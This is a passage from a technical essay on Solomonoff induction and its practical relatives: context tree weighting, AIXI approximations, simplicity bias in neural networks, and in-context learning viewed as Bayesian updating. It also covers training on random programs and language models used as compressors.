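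Γ + ℓ · [½ · log₂(n/ℓ) + 1],

where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe the tree's shape. For the coin that repeats its previous face 98% of the time, the right tree has two leaves. With D = 10 its shape takes three bits, so over 10,000 flips the method loses at most about 17 bits more than a predictor that knew the tree and the probabilities. The flips themselves have an entropy of about 1,414 bits.

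This method is close to ideal when a small suffix tree describes the source well, and researchers have used it as a benchmark for neural networks trained to imitate such predictors. It does much worse on other simple sources. On the even process, no finite window is enough, so with D = 10 its loss would stay about 0.008 bits per symbol above that of the two-state model. If each bit usually copies the one ten places earlier, the tree also has to branch on the nine bits in between, so it keeps 1,024 separate counts when two would be enough.

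### An agent that plans

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds planning to Solomonoff induction. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. Let ξ be a version of the Solomonoff mixture that predicts observations and rewards from the history h and the chosen action a. The highest expected total reward over the next m steps is

V_m(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o,r | h,a) · [r + V_{m−1}(h,a,o,r)], with V₀ = 0,

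where the sum covers every observation o and reward r. AIXI takes the action that achieves this maximum. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

Under this formula, gathering information can be worth a loss of points. In a standard test problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door with the tiger loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. An agent that knows these rules expects to lose 45 points by opening a door at once and 6.5 points by opening one after listening once. After hearing the tiger twice behind the same door, it expects to gain about 6.7 points by opening the other.

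AIXI is even further from computable than Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter (2018), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, proved that no calculation settles on AIXI's choices, even given unlimited time. A calculation can, however, eventually settle on choices whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

Veness and colleagues built a version that runs on an ordinary workstation. It replaces the Solomonoff mixture with context tree weighting, using a separate tree for each bit of the observation and reward. Instead of calculating V in full, it estimates V from a random sample of possible futures, concentrated on actions that look promising. The agent occasionally takes a random action to explore, because calculating the exact value of exploration would take too long.

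They tested it on eight small problems whose rules the agent had to learn. The last two columns of the table give the average reward per step with this planning method and with a simpler one that assumes random actions after the first.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Seconds per action | Reward | Reward with simpler planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
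| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All the results in the fourth column are at or near the best possible. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning agents on every problem where Veness and colleagues could compare them. In the extended tiger problem, the agent must listen while sitting and stand up before it can open a door. Standing up helps only if the right action follows, so the simpler planner fails. On most of the other problems, learning a good model mattered more than planning far ahead.

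Pac-Man was a much larger test, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent couldn't see the maze and received only 16 bits per step, encoding nearby walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of food, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and it improved with more experience and more simulations. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight.

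A fixed rule determines which past observations this agent can use directly. In Pac-Man, it based each prediction on the last 96 bits of history, and each step takes 26 bits, so it could look back fewer than four steps. Earlier observations affected its predictions only through the counts. The data determine the counts and the weight of each tree, but more data doesn't extend the limit. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent couldn't cope with real images or sound. They suggest replacing the recent bits with the answers to any list of yes-or-no questions about the history, which would keep the method efficient, but someone would have to choose the questions. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still describes practical approximations of AIXI as a key area of interest.

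### Searching for the summary itself

In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) proposed automating the choice of summary with an agent that searches for a map from histories to states. At the time, designers of learning agents usually worked out by hand which features of the history to keep. An agent needs some way of reducing its history because it can't count what usually follows a complete history if, as *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes, no complete history ever repeats.

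The search minimises a code length:

cost of a map = L(states | actions) + L(rewards | states, actions).

The first term penalises states that are hard to predict from one another, and the second penalises a map that drops information about rewards. Suppose each observation contains four bits. One repeats its previous value 98% of the time and equals the reward, while the other three are random. If the map keeps all four bits, encoding the states and rewards over 1,000 steps takes about 3,141 bits. If it keeps nothing, encoding takes 1,000 bits, because the rewards then look like coin flips. If it keeps only the useful bit, encoding takes about 141 bits for the states and almost none for the rewards, apart from a few bits for the estimated probabilities in each case.

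The criterion includes no penalty for failing to predict the observations, so the agent can ignore the three random bits. Veness and colleagues' agent tries to predict every bit it receives, which is the waste jacob_cannell warned about in a comment on Manfred's post.

*Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) describes two classes of map that such a search can use: suffix trees, and small machines that calculate the next state from the current state and the next observation. These machines can track a running parity, as the even process requires. Someone must still supply the class of maps, and a good map can be hard to find even within a suitable class. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008), Hutter listed the search method as a major open problem, along with whether this cost is the right one to minimise.

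### Approximations that never agree

Critics of Solomonoff induction complain that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary and that the predictions are impossible to compute. Defenders often reply to the first complaint that predictions based on different machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, and to the second that computers can approximate the predictions. Critics object that these replies can't be combined, because computable approximations need not converge.

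The objection builds on Putnam's argument. A computable predictor gives each bit of its defeating sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first n bits at most 2⁻ⁿ and the endless sequence zero. Another approximation may give that same sequence a positive probability. For example, one predictor might treat a coin as fair while another divides its weight equally between "fair" and "always heads". The second initially gives a 50% chance to every flip landing heads. If that happens, its probability of heads on the next flip approaches 1, while the first predictor's stays at 1/2. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one predictor gives positive probability to an event to which another gives zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two ending in complete disagreement despite receiving the same data.

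One reply is to accept only approximations that agree on what is possible. This restores convergence, but these approximations all rule out some of the same computable sequences, so they make assumptions about the data beyond computability. Another reply is to treat Solomonoff induction as one's real prior and the approximations only as tools for calculation. An agent would then have to hold beliefs that no physical process in it can represent, which critics doubt is possible. Bayesians who see a prior as a personal judgement can accept the conclusion, since they never expected one prior to suit everyone.

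For practical methods, the objection mostly concerns the choice of hypotheses. If two versions of context tree weighting have the same depth but different positive weights on the trees, their predictions will converge, because both give some weight to the same trees. But if their depths are five and ten, their predictions can differ forever on a source whose next bit depends on the bit seven places back.

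### Uncertainty about calculations

Manfred found no workable way to average over uncertainty about what Solomonoff induction would output. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true, and sets prices so that no trader running a fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

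For instance, suppose a tenth of the digits of π are 7s and no fast program can find a pattern in where they occur. The price of "this digit is a 7" must then approach 1/10 for digits not yet calculated, because otherwise a trader could profit by betting on all of them. The method can therefore assign sensible probabilities to those digits without proving anything about them. But it is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long the prices take to become accurate.

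## Does training a neural network resemble weighing programs by simplicity?

Sterkenburg notes that researchers regularly invoke Solomonoff induction when they try to explain why deep learning works, although nobody designed neural networks to imitate it. A large network often has far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than training examples, and it can fit even random labels. Most functions that fit a training set predict new cases no better than chance, so something must steer training towards the few that do better. One proposed answer is that networks favour simple functions, much as Solomonoff induction favours short programs.

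### Random parameters, unequal functions

A network's parameters determine which function it computes, but many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by two parameters, a and b, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine possible settings, two give x, two give −x, and five give the constant 0, because a zero in either parameter makes the output 0. With a third such parameter, 19 of the 27 settings give 0. Weighting every setting equally therefore gives some functions more weight than others, and these weights act as a prior over functions. Solomonoff induction gets its prior in a similar way, from random program bits instead of random parameters.

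In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random settings of a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded the function that the network computed with each setting.

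*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) measures a function's complexity by writing its 128 outputs as a string and running a Lempel-Ziv algorithm on it, which is related to the methods behind zip files. The algorithm builds a dictionary of the substrings it finds, and a string that needs a larger dictionary counts as more complex. The paper notes that the string depends on the order of the inputs, which isn't a property of the function. In ordinary binary order, the function that returns its first input bit gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, but in a scrambled order its string would look random.

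With the usual small starting parameters, the probability of a function f roughly halved with each extra bit of its complexity K:

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f)).

Solomonoff induction's weights have the same form. A function's probability halves with each extra bit of complexity, but the number of functions roughly doubles, so a random network's function was about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Picking functions uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

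Even a slightly weaker preference makes a large difference. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times more likely to appear. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the preference because their network's units used the function tanh. In such a network, larger starting parameters make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, as errors grow under the doubling rule. When the spread of the starting parameters was eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that random networks nearly always computed one of them.

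The researchers then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. When the target function was simple, the network with small starting parameters made far fewer errors. It usually found functions simpler than the target, while the other network found functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

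Earlier work had found the same preference for simple functions but couldn't vary it much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. This experiment is stronger evidence, though larger starting parameters may also affect training in other ways. Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs also made more errors when their starting parameters were larger. For these networks, which were too big for a full Bayesian calculation, Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity.

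### Wide networks that behave like narrow ones

Zeros also explain why a very wide network can learn from a modest amount of data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, analyse a learner that draws wide networks at random and keeps the first that labels every training example correctly. Each parameter in a drawn network takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. They assume some narrow network, the teacher, computes the correct yes-or-no labels.

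Let p be the chance that a random wide network computes exactly the teacher's function. That function always fits the data, so the learner needs at most 1/p draws on average. In effect, it chooses among about 1/p candidates that were fixed before it saw any data. Each new example eliminates some of the bad candidates, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The theorem states that more than

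[ln(1/p) + 3 · ln(2/δ)] / ε

examples are enough for an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

To find p, suppose the wide network has 100 inputs and one layer of 1,000 hidden units, while the teacher has five hidden units. The wide network computes the teacher's function if five of its units copy the teacher's and it multiplies the output of every other unit by zero. The parameters that feed the other 995 units can then take any value. Only 1,500 of the 101,000 parameters need particular values, namely the 500 that feed the five copied units and the 1,000 that multiply the units' outputs. If each parameter has 16 possible values, about 42,000 examples are enough for an error rate below 10%, with 95% probability. A bound that counted every parameter would require about 2.8 million examples.

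Extra width raises the requirement more in networks with several layers, because each copied unit must also be unaffected by the unused units in the layer before it. The requirement is then very roughly the geometric mean of those suggested by the teacher's size and the wide network's size. Many practical networks also multiply each unit's output by a separate scaling parameter, and setting that parameter to zero switches the whole unit off. The amount that extra width adds to the requirement then grows only in proportion to the width.

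The theorem applies only if a narrow teacher exists, and nobody knows whether one does for real photographs. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be to explain the error rates of two well-known image-recognition networks on the ImageNet collection. For ResNet18, which has an error rate of about 30%, the teacher would have to be one-eighth as wide as the network, with about 241,000 parameters. For ResNet50, which has an error rate of about 25%, it would have to be one-twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 parameters. Networks of this size can compute very complicated functions, so the explanation is plausible. But it is hard to check, because ordinary training may fail to find such a teacher even if one exists.

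### How much room a solution takes up

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can compute the same function. It measures how simple a solution is by the share of the parameter space that predicts almost as well. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses this idea to compare Bayesian learning over a network's parameters with a bounded form of Solomonoff induction.

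The bounded form gives equal weight to all programs of exactly T bits and stops each one at a limit on time and memory. Short programs still get more of the prior. If a program needs only 20 bits, the other T − 20 bits can be anything, so it appears in 2^(T−20) versions, which together get 2⁻²⁰ of the prior. The mixture bound then applies to every program that runs within the limits.

For networks, Bushnaq assumes yes-or-no labels, a prior that spreads its weight evenly over a box in parameter space, and a learner that updates by Bayes' rule after every label. Let w be any setting of the parameters in the box. Let C(w,ε) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the box in which the log-probabilities stay within ε bits of w's on every possible input. After N labels,

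expected loss of the learner ≤ expected loss of w + C(w,ε) + Nε.

The proof is the same as for the mixture bound. The settings close to w have a 2^(−C) share of the prior, and the loss of each is at most Nε bits higher than that of w.

Suppose w has 50 parameters that must be correct to one part in 1,024, and a million others that make no difference. Then C is 500 bits, because the million others add nothing to it. If ε is 0.001 and there are 10,000 labels, the learner's loss is at most 510 bits more than w's.

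The standard results of singular learning theory measure closeness by average error on the training distribution and let ε shrink in proportion to 1/N. The share of the parameter space within ε of the best loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient, so specifying a solution takes about λ · log₂ N bits. For an ordinary model with K independent parameters, λ is K/2, which matches the (K/2) · log₂ N bits of predictive information found for a predictor with K unknown parameters. The network that computes a · b · x has two parameters, but if the correct function is 0, λ is only 1/2, because either parameter can be zero while the other varies freely. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* also compares the learning coefficient with description length, as two notions of simplicity.

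Those standard results require every example to come independently from the same source, but Bushnaq's bound doesn't. It still holds if a network learns to classify animals from outdoor photographs and then receives indoor ones. But the bound applies to a learner that keeps updating on new labels, and a deployed network's parameters often stay fixed. It also limits only the total loss, so all 510 bits of extra loss in the example could fall on the first indoor photographs.

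The bound also holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it doesn't show that networks favour short programs. Favouring them would require every short program to have a correspondingly large share of the parameter space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for networks in general but might hold for some that can simulate a general-purpose computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate one, but Bushnaq's attempts at a proof for them kept requiring more than one bit of parameter space per bit of program. At two bits each, for example, a 100-bit program would get a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The difficulty is that the unused parameters must not disturb the simulation, whatever their values.

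### Gradient descent takes a path

Both theorems describe learners that sample or average over the whole parameter space. In practice, people train networks by gradient descent, which starts from one random setting of the parameters, calculates how a small change in each would affect the loss, moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats.

For small networks, the two approaches can give similar results. Mingard and colleagues used their measured prior to predict which functions gradient descent would find. They estimated the chance that a function with error rate e fits m training examples as (1 − e)ᵐ. A function that is wrong on an eighth of the inputs would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of fitting 64 examples. At each level of complexity, they averaged this chance over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied the average by the prior for that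 level. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found, for both sizes of starting parameters. In an earlier comparison on many datasets and network designs, some of the same researchers also found that the two approaches agree to a first approximation.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues ran the random search. The networks it found generalised as well as ones trained by gradient descent, but the experiment was feasible only with up to a few dozen training examples. In the example with five teacher units, the search could take 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ draws. So even if the prior explains why a good network generalises, we still need gradient descent to explain how anyone finds one.

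An older argument, which jacob_cannell made in discussions on LessWrong, is that neural networks save computation by sharing it. Solomonoff induction runs every program separately, even when millions of them repeat the same calculation. A deep network calculates a feature once, such as the position of an edge in a photograph, and all its later layers can use the result. Improving that feature improves everything that depends on it. Context tree weighting is fast because of the same kind of sharing. The argument is looser for networks, since a trained network doesn't contain a weighted average of separate programs. Sharing reduces the computation needed for the search, but, as others in the discussion objected, it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best network. jacob_cannell replied that finding a good enough solution with a reasonable amount of computation matters more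 in practice.

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq discusses the comparison with two of its critics, Kaarel and Dmitry. Kaarel points out that evolution, which also works by small changes, struggles to invent wheels, although wheels are a simple idea. Dmitry argues that gradient descent prefers efficient solutions only among small changes to what the network already does, so it can reach a solution only through a series of gradual improvements from the random start. Bushnaq agrees that this is a major factor in what networks can learn and calls the simple account a toy story.

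### A short program that gradient descent can't find

Parity is the clearest case of this problem. Suppose each input has 100 random bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of 1s. A short program can compute the label, because specifying the subset takes only 100 bits. The subset is also easy to find by other means, because each example gives one linear equation about it, and a computer can solve about 110 such equations in roughly a million steps.

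Dmitry states that gradient descent provably fails to find the most efficient solution. The failure comes from the gradient. If labels are written as +1 or −1 and the loss is log loss or squared error, the labels affect each parameter's gradient only through the average of the label times a quantity g, which depends on the input and the current network. If we square this average for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets and add up the squares, the total is the average of g². For a typical subset, the average of the label times g is therefore about 2⁻⁵⁰ times the usual size of g. Detecting a signal that small among the chance variation between examples takes about 2¹⁰⁰ examples, or roughly 10³⁰.

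Random sampling of networks doesn't have this problem. A network with 100 hidden units of a common type (ReLU) can compute the parity of any subset, using whole-number parameters between −128 and 127, so it is a narrow teacher in the sense of Buzaglo and colleagues. By their theorem, a randomly drawn network with 1,000 hidden units that fits about 620,000 examples has a 95% chance of an error rate below 10% on new ones. Nobody could carry out that search, but the theorem shows that the preference for simple functions doesn't cause the failure here. Gradient descent fails because it gets almost no information about which way to move.

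The failure depends on how the task is presented. If the training data also include the running parity after each bit, every step depends on at most two bits, and gradient descent can find the rule. Dmitry expects that a network with some grasp of language and logic could also solve parity, though by a more roundabout method than the shortest program. Earlier training can therefore change which programs a network is able to learn, and the prior over random parameters doesn't account for this effect.

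### Simple for which machine?

The architecture also determines which functions count as simple. Suppose a network must detect a small pattern that could appear at any of 1,000 positions in an image, and a detector for it needs nine parameters. A fully connected network needs a separate detector for each position, so 9,000 parameters must have the right values. A convolutional network uses the same nine parameters at every position. At four bits per parameter, specifying the detectors takes 36,000 bits in the fully connected network and 36 bits in the convolutional one.

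Loops cause a similar mismatch between networks and programs. A program that tracks the parity of a million bits can be a few lines long, because it repeats the same step. A network without recurrence must use separate units for the steps, each with its own parameters. Ebtekar and colleagues note that narrow networks are closely related to short programs but not identical to them. Small networks can encode small circuits, but general programs also need recurrence and external memory.

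No one has yet shown that neural networks are biased toward short programs in general. Mingard and colleagues found a bias toward strings that one compression algorithm handles well, but they tested functions whose complete tables take only 128 bits, so few that the choice of universal machine still matters. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that narrow networks take up a large share of the parameter space, but their result covers only learners that sample at random. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that modern AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they also consider it an open question whether such a result extends to all short programs and what that would mean for practical training. Mingard and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), that much more work was needed to tell whether the connection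 to Solomonoff induction is superficial or profound.

Simplicity may also be only part of why the largest networks work. Mingard and colleagues address why networks generalise at all, which they distinguish from what makes some networks better than others. They expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from preferences that training itself introduces. One such preference could be for simplicity, in the form of small circuits. Arthur Jacot has shown that, under certain assumptions, a particular measure of the size of a network's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Gradient descent would favour small circuits if it kept that measure small, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear whether practical training methods do so.

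## Does a trained network update its predictions as a Bayesian would?

A network's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but its predictions still change as it processes a sequence. This is called in-context learning. Mamba, for example, learned in training to predict "Potter" after "Harry" if "Harry Potter" had appeared once earlier in the sequence. In-context learning can match Bayesian updating very closely, even though gradient descent keeps no list of weighted hypotheses. The match arises from how log loss behaves when the training data come from many different sources.

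### The best response to a mix of tasks

Suppose someone picks a task τ at random with probability ψ(τ), generates a training sequence x from it, and doesn't tell the network which task it was. In the simplest case, each task is a coin with a different bias. Over all the tasks, the sequence has probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) · p(x|τ).

This is a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the mix of tasks. If the network gives the sequence probability π(x), its expected log loss is

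Σ ξ(x) · log₂[1/π(x)] = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖π).

Training can't change the entropy H(ξ), so it can only reduce the KL divergence D(ξ‖π). The divergence is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = π(x)/ξ(x) and averaging over the sequences that the tasks can produce gives

Σ ξ(x) · ln[π(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ Σ π(x) − Σ ξ(x) ≤ 0.

The left side is −D(ξ‖π), apart from a constant factor. The loss is therefore lowest when π(x) = ξ(x) for all of these sequences. The best prediction for the next item is then

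ξ(next|past) = Σ ψ(τ|past) · p(next|τ,past),

where ψ(τ|past) is the weight of task τ after a Bayesian update on the past. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review this argument and a series of experiments on it, many of them their own.

The proof describes the best possible network but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. The average loss also hides poor performance on rare tasks. If one training sequence in a thousand comes from a particular task, an extra loss of 10 bits on each of those sequences adds only 0.01 bits to the average.

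This affects a formula in the review for the loss on a single source μ. The correct version is

loss = H(μ) + D(μ‖ξ) + E_μ[log₂ ξ(x)/π(x)],

where the last term is the network's shortfall from the ideal mixture on data from μ. Genewein and colleagues write that term as D(ξ‖π), which averages over the whole mix and can be tiny even when the network does badly on μ.

### What a network learns from coins

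If all biases are equally likely, a particular sequence of h heads and t tails has probability

∫₀¹ θʰ(1−θ)ᵗ dθ = h! · t! / (h + t + 1)!

Three heads in a row have probability 1/4 and four have probability 1/5, so after three heads the probability of another is (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5. After h heads and t tails, the same division gives a probability of (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) for heads. A network that predicts 4/5 has an expected loss of 0.72 bits on the fourth flip, compared with 1 bit for a network that always predicts 1/2. A network that used the observed frequency, three out of three, would assign heads a probability of 1 and have an infinite loss if the fourth flip were tails, which has probability 1/5.

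The network can discard the order of the flips, but it needs the numbers of heads and tails. The predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3 after one head and no tails, and also after three heads and one tail. One more head raises the first prediction to 3/4 and the second to 5/7. The two pasts therefore belong to different causal states, and an optimal network has to represent them differently.

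In 2020 Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on such coins. According to Genewein and colleagues, the networks' predictions on new sequences matched the exact Bayesian ones, and the researchers could match the networks' internal states to those of a predictor that counts heads and tails.

The best prediction after the same flips depends on the mix of coins in training. If half the coins are fair and the other half always land heads, the best prediction after three heads is 17/18 instead of 4/5. In a harder experiment from 2023, the coin's bias changed at times that weren't shown to the network. Trained LSTMs and transformers came within roughly 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact Bayesian predictor's total loss over 256 flips. They also learned the pattern of changes in the training data, and predicted less well when the changes followed a different pattern.

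A prompt (the text or data someone gives a network before asking for a prediction) therefore supplies evidence. A prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails moves the network trained on all biases to a prediction of 71/102, or about 0.70. Some targets can't be matched with any prompt. Suppose the next coin is equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. However long the prompt, the updated weights the network gives to possible biases have a single peak, so they can't favour both values over those in between.

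A perfect Bayesian can also miss an obvious pattern. The network trained on coins never learns to predict alternating heads and tails, because none of its training tasks involved alternation. To recognise more patterns, it needs to be trained on a broader mix of tasks.

### Training on random programs

The broadest mix would include everything a program can produce. Running randomly chosen programs on a universal machine produces sequences in the proportions that Solomonoff induction assigns them. The log-loss proof then implies that the best network for those data would make the same predictions as Solomonoff induction.

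Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried a limited version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopping each after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Most random programs print little of interest, so they used a simple statistical model to choose the instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times more common.

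They proved that this preserves universality. A computable method of sampling programs gives the same probabilities as Solomonoff induction on some other universal machine if every finite beginning of a program has a positive probability and that probability shrinks to zero as the beginning gets longer. Choosing how to sample programs is thus another way of choosing the universal machine, and that choice matters when sequences are only 256 symbols long. The theorem covers only programs with no limit on length or running time.

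Grau-Moya and colleagues trained three sizes of five kinds of network: transformers, LSTMs, simple recurrent networks, and recurrent networks with an extra memory in the form of either a stack or a tape. They first tested whether such networks can learn a complicated mixture by training them on data from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian predictions. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched the total loss of context tree weighting on sequences of 256 bits. On a sample sequence, the transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones at every step.

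No exact answer is available for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared each network's loss with an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. They based this limit on the length of the program that printed the sequence, not counting instructions that had no effect. All the networks did better than the limit, and larger ones usually did better than smaller ones. The limit is loose because many programs can print the same sequence. If 1,024 equally long programs print it, the mixture's loss is 10 bits lower than the length of any one program. Beating the limit shows that the networks learned a great deal about the data, but not how close they came to the ideal.

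The networks trained on programs also did better than random guessing on other data. Transformers benefited most on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs benefited most on suffix trees.

On suffix-tree sequences of 1,024 bits instead of 256, the ideal predictor, context tree weighting, works as well as before. The LSTMs got only gradually worse, but the transformers failed badly, probably because they label each item with its position and had never seen a position beyond 256. A network that closely matches a Bayesian predictor at familiar lengths therefore hasn't necessarily learned a rule that works at every length.

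With a finite training set, a network achieves the lowest possible training loss by reproducing the frequencies of its training sequences, as the formula from Grau-Moya and colleagues implies. They trained each network on 64 million sequences, a tiny share of the 2²⁵⁶ possible binary sequences of length 256. To predict new sequences well, the network has to generalise from the sample. The log-loss proof doesn't explain this generalisation, which depends on the network's inductive bias.

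Young and Witbrock (2024) proposed in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method, noting that transformers can in principle emulate any Turing machine, given unlimited precision or size. But trained transformers generalise much better on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory than on tasks that need a stack or a tape. Young and Witbrock therefore also suggested that a transformer might be better described as a mixture of simpler machines. This weaker claim fits the experiments better, since the even process and many other regular sequences need only a few states.

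### Choosing programs by what the learner can learn

Random programs are an inefficient source of training data because few of them contain anything new to a partly trained network. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to write programs for the first, the learner. Both networks start with random parameters. In each round, the generator writes programs, a universal machine runs them, and the learner takes one training step to predict their output. The generator then receives a reward for programs that suit the learner's current abilities.

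Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding outputs that were hard to predict, but a generator can satisfy that reward by printing random bytes. This is the difference between entropy and epiplexity, since random bytes have a high loss and nothing to learn. They replaced it with a measure of whether an output would continue the learner's recent progress:

reward = |Σ gᵢ · sᵢ · (θᵢ,past − θᵢ,now)|,

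where θᵢ is the learner's i-th parameter, gᵢ is the rate at which the loss on the output changes with that parameter, and sᵢ is a step size set by the training method. The past value comes from halfway through the training so far. An output the learner already predicts well produces almost no gradient, so it earns almost nothing. Random bytes do produce a gradient, but it usually has little to do with the direction in which the learner has been moving. The absolute value leaves a gap in this reasoning, because an output that would reverse the recent progress earns as much as one that would continue it.

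The learner never trained on natural data. Cowsik and colleagues nevertheless found that its log loss on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA fell predictably as they spent more computation C, following

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α).

The formula predicts that the loss will stop falling at level E. When they drew programs from a fixed distribution instead, the loss fell much more slowly. A third source, sequences generated by random grammars, helped a lot with text-like data but less consistently with other data.

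The exponents α, which describe the rate of improvement, were similar to those for networks trained directly on natural data, but the losses were not necessarily similar. Training on programs can't teach a network facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. Natural data also influenced the experiment indirectly, because Cowsik and colleagues chose the learning rates and other settings by the networks' average loss on web text and DNA. They chose the reward formula after trying several at small scale.

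The results support the idea that some regularities, such as copying and nesting, occur in very different kinds of data. They also add a practical qualification to the universality theorem. Two ways of sampling programs can both be universal, but one can be far more useful for a given amount of computation.

### Language models as compressors

Language models learn from human writing instead of random programs. If that writing is varied enough, the log-loss proof suggests that they should also learn to adapt to unfamiliar sequences. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested this by using the predictions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to compress images and speech. Chinchilla had trained on text, and its parameters stayed fixed during the test. The table gives Genewein and colleagues' figures for the compressed size as a percentage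 of the original.

| Data | Chinchilla | Standard format for that kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 48.0% | 61.7% (PNG) |
| Speech | 21.0% | 30.3% (FLAC) |

These figures exclude the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test used one gigabyte of data. The model and the compressed images together would take up about 140.5 gigabytes, or 14,050% of the images' original size. Chinchilla saves 13.7% of the original size compared with PNG, so the model and its compressed images would take up less space than PNG files only after about 1,000 gigabytes of images, if it continued to compress them equally well.

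Whether to count the model's size depends on the question. A two-part code must count it, because otherwise the model could contain the data. But Chinchilla was not fitted to these images, so its success in compressing them, even without counting its size, is still evidence that it adapts to new data as it processes it.

In 2025 Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues showed that much smaller networks can compress data better than standard methods, even when the network's own size is counted. They trained networks with up to 20 million parameters on text, images and audio, or on some of these, and tested them on one gigabyte of new data. At two bytes per parameter, the largest network takes up 40 megabytes, or 4% of the data's original size. However, the networks beat standard methods only on the kinds of data they were trained on. For example, a network trained on text and images didn't compress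 audio well.

Somewhere between 20 million and a few billion parameters, networks seem to become able to compress kinds of data they were not trained on. Size may not be the only cause, because the large models also trained on far more text from more varied sources. Genewein and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Beliefs inside the network

Good compression doesn't reveal how a network arrives at its predictions, so researchers train a small network on a process they understand completely and examine its internal workings. Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of its state with probability 0.85 or each of the other letters with probability 0.075. An observer who reads A and then B should assign probability 0.36 to state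 A, 0.59 to B and 0.05 to C. Reading B and then A swaps the probabilities of A and B, so the order of observations matters, unlike with flips of a coin of fixed bias.

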